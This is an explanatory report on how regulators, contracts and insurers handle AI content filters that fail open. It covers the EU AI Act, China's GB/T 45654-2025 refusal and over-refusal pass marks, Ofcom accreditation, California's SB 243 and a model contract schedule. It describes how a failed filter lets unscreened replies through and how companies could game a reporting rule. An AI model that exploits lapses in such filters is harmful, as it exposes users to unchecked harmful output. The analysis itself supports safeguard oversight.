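The main rules on AI safeguards in the EU, China, the UK and California set no minimum uptime for filters. China sets pass marks for a model's answers to test questions, and the UK grades the evidence that developers collect about their detection tools. The EU and California mostly require companies to have suitable safeguards.

### Does the EU's AI Act cover a chatbot's filter?

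The EU's AI Act places its strictest safety duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that scores people's credit. According to *Article 15*, the European Commission's online copy of that part of the Act, providers must declare in the instructions for use these systems' accuracy levels and the metrics they used. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers can use backups and "fail-safe plans" to achieve this, but the Act doesn't require them or specify which kind of failure is safe.

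A declared miss rate would help a bank compare suppliers, and the bank could complain if its own tests found a much higher one. But most chatbot filters probably fall outside Article 15, because the Act defines "safety component" more narrowly than the usual sense of a filter or guardrail. The amended definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, covers a component that "fulfils a safety function" or whose failure endangers "the health and safety of persons or property". The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the definition, explains that a component has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A component that only assists users or automates work doesn't qualify.

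A filter that blocks insults and political rhetoric would fail this test. One that blocks instructions for self-harm would probably pass, but it is less clear whether one that blocks help with fraud protects "property". Because the definition emphasizes intended purpose, a vendor could also market the same filter as brand protection and then argue that it has no safety function. The part of the definition about dangerous failures might still cover it.

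A filter that meets the definition is high-risk only if it also belongs to a product that EU safety law already regulates and that needs an outside assessment, or to a use on the Act's own list, such as running critical infrastructure. A bank's chatbot fits neither category. A talking toy might qualify, so the same filter could be high-risk in the toy and unregulated on the bank's website. But if a bank uses AI for credit scoring, the whole system must meet Article 15, including any checks inside it.

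None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The European Parliament gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. Until those standards exist, providers have no agreed way to measure the accuracy they will have to declare.

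### An EU ban that depends on working safeguards

One EU rule that does apply affects filters more directly: a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The law firm DLA Piper says the ban starts on 2 December 2026. It covers systems built for this purpose, as well as general image generators if such output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" it.

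The European Parliament and Council list prompt guardrails, content classifiers and filters among the possible safeguards, along with cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output they target or make it sufficiently unlikely. Providers must plan for foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards, and must correct misuse that they observe or that others report.

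If an image generator's output filter fails open for 43 minutes a month, the provider depends on the model's own refusals during that time. It could argue that any illegal image was not "reproducible", because users can't create one whenever they like. That argument would be much weaker if users could cause the failure, for example with a prompt too long for the filter to read. The ban is too new for courts to have settled the point, but a provider would be safer if its filter failed closed.

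The ban is less strict for businesses that use these generators, which break it only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. A shop that set its image tool to fail open to avoid interruptions would therefore seem not to break the ban, but the provider that offered the setting might.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have further duties, and can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code, published in July 2025, calls for safeguards, such as input and output filtering, that can withstand jailbreaks and similar attacks. It also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. But whether an incident counts as serious depends on the harm it causes, so a filter outage that caused no such harm would normally go unreported.

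### China's pass marks

China has set numerical thresholds for both kinds of error. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and contains three tests of a model's answers.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 for a manual check and 1,000 for an automated one | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
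| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

A model that refused everything would pass the first two tests and fail the third. The third test uses deliberately sensitive questions about subjects such as Chinese history, ethnicity and gender, so a model that refused 5% of them would probably refuse a much smaller share of ordinary requests. Providers should refresh all three question banks at least once a month, which keeps the tests useful for longer than a fixed benchmark.

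The list of 31 risks includes violence and invasion of privacy, but also incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image. Another country could copy the paired tests without the list.

A short note defines "model-generated content" as what the model produces before any further processing, so the 90% test leaves out the output filter. A company with a well-behaved model could pass even if its filter never worked, and an excellent filter would not help a weak model pass. The standard separately requires providers to screen what users type, using keywords, classifiers or other means, but sets no accuracy or uptime target for that screening. It also requires backups for models, tools and other components, "with a focus on ensuring business continuity", which a chatbot would arguably achieve by continuing to answer without its filter.

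The provider builds the question banks itself. The standard encourages it to improve the model with a bank of risky questions and then retest, but doesn't require that bank to be different from the one used for assessment. A model could therefore pass because the provider had already used the test questions to improve it. A model that refused only 93% of the questions it should refuse would also pass a 300-question test by chance about one time in ten.

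These numbers have limited legal force. The "T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended rather than mandatory, and only the 90% figure is in the main text, with the two refusal rates in a reference appendix. But the standard is meant to support the registration of AI services that can influence public opinion, so a provider that ignored it might have trouble launching. CSET, the American research centre that translated the standard, finds it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so hard and update their models so quickly.

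### The UK's marks for evidence

Section 121 of the UK's Online Safety Act lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, order a social media or search service to use accredited technology to find terrorism content or child sexual abuse material. To be accredited, a tool must meet standards that the government approves. The UK government's *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content*, published on 4 September 2026, does not set a minimum level of accuracy.

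The draft Ofcom published in May, part of its *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), shows how the scheme works, though details may have changed since. An assessor asks the developer a series of questions and grades the evidence. Robust and comprehensive evidence earns five points, evidence with notable limitations earns one, and missing or misleading evidence earns none. The assessor then converts the points into scores out of 100.

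A tool must score at least 80 on its performance measurements and at least 40 on each of the other objectives. It must also score at least 60 on each of four broader principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. The further requirement of a weighted average of at least 60 across the four principles is redundant, because scores of 60 or more can't average less than 60.

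The requirement for performance measurements is demanding. Five of Ofcom's sample questions cover them. A developer assessed on those five would need full marks on at least four, because three fives and two ones make only 17 points out of 25, or 68%, which is below the pass mark. Full marks can require independently verified results from large and varied tests. The false-positive rate is the only figure every developer must report.

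A developer with a mediocre detector and thorough tests could outscore one with a better detector and thin records. The assessor has to accept that the tool can detect the content and suits its intended use, but there is no numerical threshold for this judgement. Outages count for less, since "Robust incident handling and recovery" is one of the objectives that need a score of only 40, provided that the overall robustness score reaches 60.

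Ofcom originally considered testing the tools itself. It proposed an audit for every tool, with independent performance testing as a possible second stage, according to its *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), written by the consultancy PUBLIC. Britain's National Crime Agency suggested that testing every tool on the same datasets would help build trust. But Ofcom rejected mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026).

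In its reply to the consultation, Ofcom objected that it would have no straightforward way of knowing whether developers had run a common test honestly if they ran it themselves. That is a good reason to distrust self-testing, but it favours independent testing over an audit of developers' own results. Cost is a stronger objection. PUBLIC estimated that an audit-only scheme would cost £233,000 to £1.8 million to set up and £146,000 to £628,000 a year to run. With independent testing, those ranges rose to £1.2 million to £9.3 million and £340,000 to £1.1 million. Much of the extra money would go on storing and handling illegal material securely. Most prompts for testing a chatbot's filter are legal to own, so a similar scheme for AI filters should be cheaper.

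Accreditation also happens before anyone installs the tool, so it can't show whether the tool stays switched on. Ofcom has not yet decided when a software update will require a new assessment.

### California's rule for companion chatbots

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, comes closest to legally requiring systems to fail closed. It covers companion chatbots but not those used only for customer service. An operator may not let a companion chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service.

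The law clearly forbids running the chatbot with no protocol, but it is less clear about a protocol that has stopped working. If the detector goes down for an hour, the operator still has a written policy, trained staff and a web page describing both. On one reading, it is still "maintaining" the protocol and can leave the chatbot running. On another, a protocol that can't detect anything isn't being maintained, and the chatbot has to stop.

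The second reading fits the law's purpose better but could leave a person in distress with an error message. An operator can avoid the choice by writing a protocol with a degraded mode, which shows everyone a crisis line and uses a simpler filter for replies. Regulators could help by confirming that such a protocol complies.

From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number falls when fewer users are in distress or when the detector is broken. The state would also need the screened share to tell which had happened.

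Unlike an SLA, SB 243 gives users a remedy of their own. A person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But someone who never received a referral may not know that a detector should have triggered one, and only the operator has the records to prove it.

### When an EU bank buys a guardrail

A European bank has to negotiate service levels whether or not the AI Act covers its filter. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to EU banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Its Article 30 requires every contract for a technology service to describe the service levels and include notice periods for termination.

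The requirements are stricter if the service supports a "critical or important function", meaning one whose failure would seriously damage the bank's business or its compliance with financial law. The contract must then set precise performance targets that the bank can monitor. The supplier must warn the bank of developments that could materially affect the service, test its contingency plans and accept audits. The bank must also be able to end the contract without disrupting its business.

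A filter on a chatbot that gives out branch opening hours probably doesn't support a critical function, but a filter on a chatbot that can make payments might. If it does, using a preview filter that its vendor offers "as is" and can withdraw without notice would be very hard to reconcile with DORA.

DORA doesn't specify which indicator the targets should use. A target based on error codes would be precise enough to comply, even though it can count unfiltered replies as successes. DORA tells banks and suppliers to consider standard clauses from public authorities, so financial supervisors could write a clause that bases the target on completed checks instead. Banks are mainly responsible for having a proper contract, but this strengthens their bargaining position, because a supplier that refuses every such clause will lose European banks as customers.

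### Lawsuits over safety claims

American states can act against misleading safety claims without an AI-specific law, because their consumer-protection laws ban deceptive statements to customers. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. The allegations are unproven. A state could bring a similar suit against a company that advertised that it screens every message while knowing that its filter lets messages through unscreened when it fails.

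Such a case holds a company to its advertising, somewhat as an SLA holds it to a contract. It can also protect people who have no contract with the filter's supplier. However, the case may take years, and nobody can predict the remedy. Lawsuits also give companies a reason to be vague. A claim of "industry-leading safeguards" is harder to disprove than a published figure for the screened share, so companies may voluntarily disclose less as suits increase. Mandatory disclosure would remove the advantage of staying silent.

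### How the instruments compare

| Instrument | What it measures | Who tests | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Declared accuracy and resilience of high-risk systems | Provider, and sometimes an outside assessor | Corrections or fines, once the duties apply |
| AI Act, ban on sexual images | Whether safeguards reliably prevent the output | Provider, then the authorities | System can't be sold, and fines |
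| GB/T 45654-2025 | Safe answers, refusals and needless refusals | Provider, with authorities and outside testers able to use the same methods | "Non-compliant" result, which may hinder registration |
| UK accuracy standards | Quality of the developer's evidence | Developer tests, then Ofcom or its appointee grades the evidence | No accreditation, so Ofcom can't require the tool |
| SB 243 | Whether a protocol exists, and the number of referrals | Operator | Chatbot may not run, and injured users can sue |
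| DORA | Service levels in the contract | Bank and supplier | Remedies under the contract, and possible action against the bank |
| State consumer-protection law | Truth of the company's claims | State, in court | Court orders or financial penalties |

If a filter checked only 95% of requests last month, nothing listed in the table would reveal that figure unless a bank's DORA contract happened to count completed checks.

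### A draft reporting rule

A regulator could close this gap without choosing a maximum miss rate. A first draft might read:

1. A business that offers the public an AI product with a safety component must publish the screened share for each month, separately for inputs, outputs and actions. It must also publish how many unscreened items took effect.
2. The business must state how each check fails, and give 30 days' notice before making it fail less strictly.
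3. If more than 1% of items go unscreened for a total of 15 minutes in one day, the business must tell the regulator and its business customers within an hour. It must tell the public within a week of the repair.

The duty falls on the business that offers the product because only it can see every item that should have been checked. Its suppliers would have to hand over their verdict records. The public notice comes later because announcing that a filter has failed open would tell people when to attack.

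If OpenAI's 36-hour moderation incident in November 2025 had stopped every check for the chatbot in the worked example, and the chatbot had failed open, the rule would have required the bank to report that 95% of requests were screened and 50,000 were not.

Some regulators could introduce parts of this without a new statute. In the UK, the assessor's questions are not part of the standards that the government approves, so Ofcom could ask developers for screened-share records under the objective on incident handling. In the EU, the people writing the delayed technical standards could define the screened share as a measure of resilience.

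### How companies could game the rule

The easiest way to game the rule would be to shrink the list of items due for a check. If a faulty server let some prompts bypass the filter, the bank could claim afterwards that those prompts had never needed checking. The rule should therefore require a list of exclusions, published in advance, with the number of items in each.

A company could also switch to a worse filter that rarely breaks. In the worked example, a classifier available 99.9% of the time catches about 899 harmful requests a month. A local word list that never failed but caught only 60% would stop 600. Its screened share would be higher, at 100%, but it would let through about 300 more harmful requests. To prevent this, the company should have to publish the filter's version and its latest independent test results, including the miss rate and the false-block rate. China's paired tests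 are a useful model, although the rule could require publication without setting a pass mark.

The first draft also gives companies a reason not to have a filter, since it covers only products that have one. A better version would cover every product of a given kind, and a company without a filter would report a screened share of zero.

The deadline for notices has a similar flaw. If the hour began when the business noticed an outage, the business would have a reason not to check for outages. The hour should begin when the records first show that the limit has been passed, which gives the business a reason to set up an alarm.

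A false statement about the failure mode is easier to catch. Once a year, an auditor could block the filter's connection in a test copy of the product and see what happens to the next request. The test copy would need the same settings as the live one, which the auditor could confirm by comparing their configuration files.

Requiring companies to publish how many unscreened items took effect would push them towards failing closed (refusing requests when a safety component is down), because refused requests wouldn't count. That is useful when an agent is about to delete data but harmful when a self-harm detector fails. For components that offer help, the rule should instead count conversations that had neither a working detector nor a visible crisis line.

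### What the rule would cost

The main expense would be staff time. Suppose the bank spends 120 hours building the report, five hours a month checking it and 20 hours a year on the failure test. At $80 an hour, that comes to $9,600 at the start and $6,400 a year afterwards. The bank would then spend more each year on reporting than on the filter itself, which costs $4,800 a year.

If the filter really is available 99.9% of the time, the benefit of reporting is small. Failing open lets through about one extra harmful request a month, which costs the bank about $7,700 a year, assuming, as before, that each one costs $640. Reporting wouldn't prevent all of those losses.

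The rule is more valuable when the filter is working much less than anyone realises. If a configuration error sent 10% of the bank's traffic past the filter for a month, about 90 more harmful requests would get through, at a cost of $57,600. Preventing one such month would pay for nine years of reporting. Nobody knows how common these errors are, because companies don't have to measure them. A regulator could find out by trying the rule for a year with a small group of volunteers.

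Suppliers could also lower the cost of reporting. If 5,000 customers of one filter each built their own report, they would spend $48 million in total. If the supplier built a standard report for $500,000, the cost would be $100 per customer, plus some work to connect each customer's logs. The rule should therefore require suppliers to provide their records in a common format.

Even then, the full rule would be excessive for a shop whose chatbot answers questions about deliveries. The shop could publish how its filter fails in one sentence, without new software. The monthly figures and outage notices make more sense for companion chatbots, agents that move money and models that could help someone cause mass harm. Limiting the rule by company size instead would be simpler to administer, but it would exempt a small companion app with a few thousand vulnerable users and cover a large retailer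 whose chatbot can do little damage.

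## What customers could demand in contracts

A customer can ask its supplier for the screened share without waiting for a regulator. It can also ask for faster verdicts, test results and better compensation. The bank in the worked example could attach the schedule below to its $400-a-month contract for a separate filter, but other buyers would need different numbers.

### A model schedule

| Clause | Term |
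|---|---|
| Screened share | At least 99.9% a month, counted separately for inputs and outputs |
| Added delay | 99% of verdicts within one second |
| Failure mode | "No verdict" code within five seconds, then the backup filter, then a rule for each type of request |
| Marker | On every reply, stating whether the check was complete, partial or missing |
| Notice | Outages within five minutes, planned changes 30 days ahead, urgent changes within 24 hours |
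| Hidden test | Every quarter, blocking at least 88% of 1,000 harmful items and at most 0.7% of 2,000 harmless ones |
| Reported misses | Answer within two working days, and a fix or an explanation within 14 days |
| Audit logs | Kept for 13 months and available within five working days |
| Remedies | 25% of the monthly fee for each 0.1 percentage point below 99.9%, up to the whole fee. Investigation costs above that credit, with total payments limited to a year's fees. Right to leave after two missed targets in six months |

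The 99.9% target for the screened share matches the uptime that Microsoft and AWS already promise, but late verdicts also count against it. Web firewalls come with a similar promise, and at least one supplier of AI filters already produces the necessary data. According to Google Cloud's *Enum InvocationResult (0.4.0)*, each direct call to Google's Model Armor returns a result showing whether all, some or none of its filters ran. The bank should count a verdict as valid only if every filter it pays for ran. It should also check its own settings, because Google Cloud's *Get started with Apigee Model Armor policies* describes an option to ignore partial failures. A supplier could reasonably refuse responsibility for requests the bank never sent, or for traffic above an agreed quota.

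Without a limit on delay, a filter could take 4.9 seconds over every message and still have a perfect screened share, while making the chatbot unbearably slow. The closest published term is Google's speed target for some Gemini models, which doesn't cover filters. The same Google Cloud SLA excludes errors caused by a customer setting a shorter deadline than the server's default. A filter supplier with that exclusion could refuse to count any timeout at the bank's five-second limit, so the schedule has to state that limit. The supplier can fairly insist on measuring delay from when a request reaches its servers, since it doesn't run the bank's network.

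The bank is mostly responsible for the failure mode, which is what the chatbot does when neither filter returns a verdict. The chatbot could answer general questions from a prewritten menu, refuse questions about accounts and hold payments for a member of staff. It has to tell these requests apart without reading the message, for example by the page the customer is on or the tool the chatbot is about to use. Google Cloud lets Gemini Enterprise customers choose a failure mode for each app, which is less precise than choosing one for each type of request. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise*, blocked queries don't count as SLA violations in either mode. A customer that chooses to block queries during a Model Armor outage would therefore probably get no credit for the conversations it lost. Under the model schedule, a missing verdict counts against the supplier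 whatever the chatbot does next.

Azure OpenAI already puts an error note on unfiltered replies. The schedule also requires a marker on checked replies, so that a missing marker serves as a warning. The wording should be plain. In *GPT-4 content_filter_error*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, Azure customers treated the note as a bug that had broken their software, in one case for four days. One participant pointed out that the message seemed to mean there was no filtering. A supplier has little excuse for refusing to send a marker, though it can't promise that the marker will survive a gateway run by someone else.

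### Changes, tests and records

Suppliers already offer parts of the notice clause. Oracle lets customers pin a guardrails version and look up when it will retire, according to Oracle's *Pin a Guardrails Version in OCI Generative AI*. Google's Model Armor also lets customers pin a filter version, and a version keeps working for 90 days after Google classes it as "Legacy", according to Google Cloud's *Set the filter version*. Customers who choose the "Stable" setting instead get each new stable version automatically. In September 2026 this moved them to version 3 in most regions, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*.

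A customer that pins a version number may still receive a different classifier. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* appears to list two updates under version 4, in September and November 2026. The November update made the filter catch more attacks, but Google gave no figures. Lakera's *Container version* (2025) describes one filter change only as "Adjust v2 thresholds for a reasonable TPR/FPR tradeoff." A customer couldn't tell from this whether the filter would block more messages or fewer. The contract should therefore require notice of any change to the classifier or its thresholds, with before-and-after results on the same test. A supplier could refuse to delay an urgent fix by 30 days or to run an old version forever.

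The pass marks for the hidden test allow for chance. With a pass mark of 88%, a supplier whose filter really blocks 90% of harmful requests would fail fewer than one test in 50. The limit of 0.7% on false blocks leaves a similar margin above the filter's true rate of 0.4%. At $20 an item, the 3,000 items would cost $60,000 a quarter, or 50 times what the bank pays for the filter over a year. The bank can't commission this test alone, but 5,000 customers could share it for $48 a year each.

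The closest thing to such a guarantee now on offer is a certificate under AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). The version in AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, from July 2026, calls for real-time filtering of inputs and for outside experts to test for harmful outputs at least every three months. It sets no pass mark, and measuring the filter's delay and error rates is optional. It gives a 10% change in test performance as an example of a change that needs formal approval. If that means percentage points, a filter's miss rate could rise from 10% to almost 20% before anyone had to approve the change.

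AIUC-1 also calls for companies to set their own deadlines for fixing weaknesses found in attack testing. The model schedule's 14 days would be too long for a spreading attack, so the notice clause lets the supplier make urgent changes first and explain them within a day. A supplier could reasonably refuse to promise a fix for every miss.

Logs take little storage. If each record takes 200 bytes, 13 months of the bank's traffic fits into 2.6 gigabytes. That period covers a yearly audit with a month to spare. AIUC-1 calls for logs of system activity but makes protection against tampering optional. A supplier could reasonably refuse to store customers' messages or to show the bank anything about its other customers.

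### What the bank can build itself

The bank can deal with many failures without the supplier's agreement. The cheapest measure is code that withholds any reply marked as unchecked, and Azure OpenAI already provides the marker. Ten hours of work at $80 an hour would cost $800. The bank can also record when each request left its gateway and when the verdict came back, so that it has its own evidence in a dispute.

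Adding a second filter is a bigger step, but the bank doesn't have to buy it from its model provider. Model Armor, for instance, can screen models on any cloud or on a customer's own machines, according to agentgateway, a gateway software project. Suppose the bank ran a second filter on all its traffic, at the same price and with the same 0.4% false-block rate. If the two filters' mistakes were unrelated, the second would wrongly refuse about 3,980 more requests a month. Those refusals would cost about $2,400, on top of the filter's $400 fee. At $640 for each harmful request that gets through, the second filter would pay for itself by catching five of the 100 that the first misses. If the filters were trained on similar data, the second might catch fewer than five, so the bank should test them together before paying for both.

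If the bank can negotiate only a few clauses, it should ask for version pinning to stop the supplier from retuning the hosted classifier, notice of planned updates, and records that show why verdicts are late. The bank can't provide any of these itself.

### One month at 99.5%

Suppose a surge of traffic slows the filter for eight hours, spread over two days. That month, the filter fails to return a valid verdict in time for 5,000 of the bank's 1,000,000 requests, so the screened share is 99.5%. It returns an error for 600, answers 3,900 too late, and runs only some of its checks on the other 500. About five of the 5,000 requests are harmful.

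Under an ordinary SLA, only the 600 errors count, so official uptime is 99.94%. That is above the 99.9% target, and the bank gets no credit. The bank can prove the errors from its request logs. Its timestamps show that other verdicts arrived late, but not whether the supplier or the network was slow. The partial checks look like passes unless the bank's software saved the field that reports them. AWS says it may give credits at its discretion when something outside its uptime formula affects availability, but the bank can't insist on them.

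Under the model schedule, the bank gets an alert within five minutes and can match all 5,000 failures to the supplier's records. The bank's software sends them to the backup filter, which catches three of the five harmful requests and wrongly blocks about 250 harmless ones. The screened share is 0.4 percentage points below target, so the supplier owes the bank the whole $400 fee. As before, one harmful request in five leads to a $3,200 investigation. In about two out of three such months, neither of the two remaining harmful requests leads to an investigation, and the bank receives only the $400. If one does, the bank receives $3,200.

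| | Ordinary SLA, chatbot fails open | Model schedule, with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Official result | 99.94% uptime | 99.5% screened share |
| Failures the bank can prove | 600 errors and perhaps some late verdicts | All 5,000 |
| Average cost to the bank | $3,200 | $1,430 |
| Average payment to the bank | $0 | About $1,470 |

Most of the drop in cost comes from the backup, which the bank could have installed under the ordinary SLA. But without the marker, the 500 partly checked requests would not have reached the backup.

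The payment roughly matches the bank's loss, but the supplier might not be able to afford it. If 5,000 similar customers shared the filter, they would all claim for the same two days. The supplier would owe about $7.4 million, nearly four times its monthly income of $2 million. If such a month came once a year, the supplier would have to add about $120 to each $400 monthly bill to cover the payments. On average, customers would then get back what they had paid in extra charges. The main benefit would be that the supplier could make money by avoiding the next failure.

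### Leaving, and passing on claims

The right to leave helps the bank when a filter keeps failing, though it doesn't repay the bank for a bad month. Its value depends on what the bank has paid in advance. Microsoft lets customers cancel pay-as-you-go subscriptions before the end of any billing period, but customers who prepay for Azure forfeit what they don't use, and those with a compute savings plan owe the full amount even if their agreement ends. A bank that had bundled its filter into a large prepaid deal could therefore lose money by switching, even if its contract allowed it to leave. The schedule should include a refund of unused prepayments. The bank's threat to leave is also more believable if it has a working backup.

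Customers could demand an indemnity, which is a vendor's promise to cover claims that other people bring against the customer. Service credits don't cover such claims. For example, a stranger might sue a bank after a fraudster used its chatbot, and the bank may well face that claim alone. Chubb, an insurer, warns that businesses may be held responsible for harmful outputs because they authorised the system and relied on it, even if the AI vendor was partly at fault.

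Microsoft's copyright commitment shows that a vendor will sometimes accept such claims if customers keep its required safeguards on. A filter supplier could offer similar terms for incidents where its records show a missing verdict, but exclude cases where the bank saw the marker and sent the reply anyway. It would have good reason to refuse an unlimited indemnity for every miss, because one new jailbreak could lead to claims from all its customers at once.

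### Whether insurance covers a failed filter

Insurers already sell cover for AI mistakes. Mosaic, a Bermuda-based insurer, offers up to €15 million with aiSure, the AI insurance business of the German reinsurer Munich Re. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* explains that the policy pays when a system misses an agreed accuracy target, not after a cyberattack or an outage. One example is a tool guaranteed to identify at least 98% of fraudulent transactions. A supplier could in principle insure the 88% pass mark in the same way. But the worked month would not trigger such a policy, because the filter's verdicts were missing or late rather than wrong.

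According to Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*, outages and negligent deployment still fall under cyber policies and errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes. But the bank can't assume that its existing policies will pay, because Armilla (2026) reports that traditional insurers increasingly exclude or restrict AI risks. Armilla has an interest in saying this, since it sells specialist AI insurance, but the bank should still ask its insurer in writing whether it's covered if a filter fails open.

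The evidence insurers need is another obstacle. Munich Re estimates the chance of underperformance from a model's past results, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, and Mosaic needs records that compare predictions with what actually happened. Insurers can get this evidence for payment fraud because cardholders notice charges they didn't make. The podcast Data Science Conversations lists a 99.9% guarantee for card-fraud prevention among Munich Re's successful cases. A chatbot filter's misses mostly go unnoticed, so an insurer would have to rely on something like the hidden test. Insurers can still cover some products that face attackers, since Munich Re also lists a performance guarantee for BforeAI, whose software tries to predict cyberattacks.

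Armilla, which arranges policies backed by Lloyd's of London and other insurers, offers the closest match to a warranty on a safeguard. Its warranty pays if an AI product misses a threshold in the vendor's contract. Armilla's *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance* describes an assistant for a large bank's financial advisers, where the warranty supported "resistance to jailbreaking and sensitive-data disclosure". That warranty applied to the whole assistant, but a threshold for a separate filter could work the same way.

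A warranty can also pay sooner than a typical errors-and-omissions policy. A broker quoted in *Chatbots Can Go Awry. Is There an Insurance Hedge for That?* (Weldon, 2025) says a customer would have to sue the technology provider to collect under such a policy.

Armilla's separate liability policy covers third-party claims up to $25 million per company and $5 million per model, according to its *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*. Armilla sets prices using a technical review of each system and its own data about AI risks. Thaler's *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure* (2025) reports the chief executive's claim that the company doesn't need years of claims data because it can project the probability that a model will fail. That is plausible for ordinary errors on steady traffic, but less plausible for jailbreaks, because their failure rate depends on attacks that nobody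 has invented yet.

Policies tied to AIUC-1 rely on testing too. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, claims to be the first company with such a policy. According to Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*, certification involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures across six areas. If spread evenly, that would be about 830 per area, enough to support a claim of a fairly low failure rate if the scenarios really differed. ElevenLabs says companies can now insure against, for example, an agent telling a customer something incorrect. But AIUC-1's controls for input filtering don't cover what should happen when the filter is down, so a certified product could still fail open. AIUC states that neither certification nor assurance guarantees safety.

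The bank could also buy insurance directly. Munich Re offers it to companies for AI they have built or bought (*Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions*). The insurer would want performance data that the supplier may hold, which is another reason to secure the test results and logs by contract. Insurance would hardly be worth the paperwork for losses of $1,430 in a bad month. It makes more sense for a rare loss of several million dollars, particularly if the supplier couldn't pay it.

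### Who can get these terms

A large bank may spend millions a year with the same cloud company, which would give it leverage that a $400 monthly fee does not. Suppliers give big customers special attention. In January 2026, Google Cloud sent a team to work alongside the developers of a leading telecoms company, and it credits the visit with improvements to Model Armor's "information experience", which presumably means its documentation. This was help with using the product rather than a better contract. In negotiating terms, a European bank can also cite the service levels and audit rights that DORA may require. A large bank could probably obtain the marker, the logs, notice and the right to leave. It might get a screened-share target at a higher price, but an unlimited indemnity is very unlikely.

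A small firm usually has to accept standard terms, but it can choose a supplier that already marks unchecked replies and allows version pinning, and write its own code to withhold unchecked replies. It can't afford a hidden test or an audit alone. AIUC suggests pooled assurance, in which many financial institutions share the work of checking a provider. A trade association could organise the same for small firms. AIUC acknowledges that relying on a few assessors or test methods can give everyone the same false confidence.

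A public buyer can put the schedule into its invitation to bid, before it commits to a supplier. If several departments use the same terms, suppliers have a reason to build the reports once and offer them to other customers. The buyer can also require publication of the results, which a private bank might prefer to avoid. Strict terms may leave the buyer with one bidder or none, so it should insist on the marker, the logs and the screened share, and let bidders compete on the targets and remedies. It can also build its own checks, as the developers of GOV.UK Chat did.

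End users take no part in contract negotiations, and each has too little at stake to hire a lawyer. Under the model schedule, the bank receives the $400 credit even though its customers received the unchecked replies. The bank and its supplier may also both benefit from keeping failures secret.

The contract could also guarantee the bank's right to publish the share of its replies that the filter screens, and the bank could promise its own customers a visible notice on any reply that no filter has checked. A supplier might accept a clause that lets outsiders who are harmed claim compensation from it directly, up to a fixed limit, but the bank would have to ask for this on their behalf.
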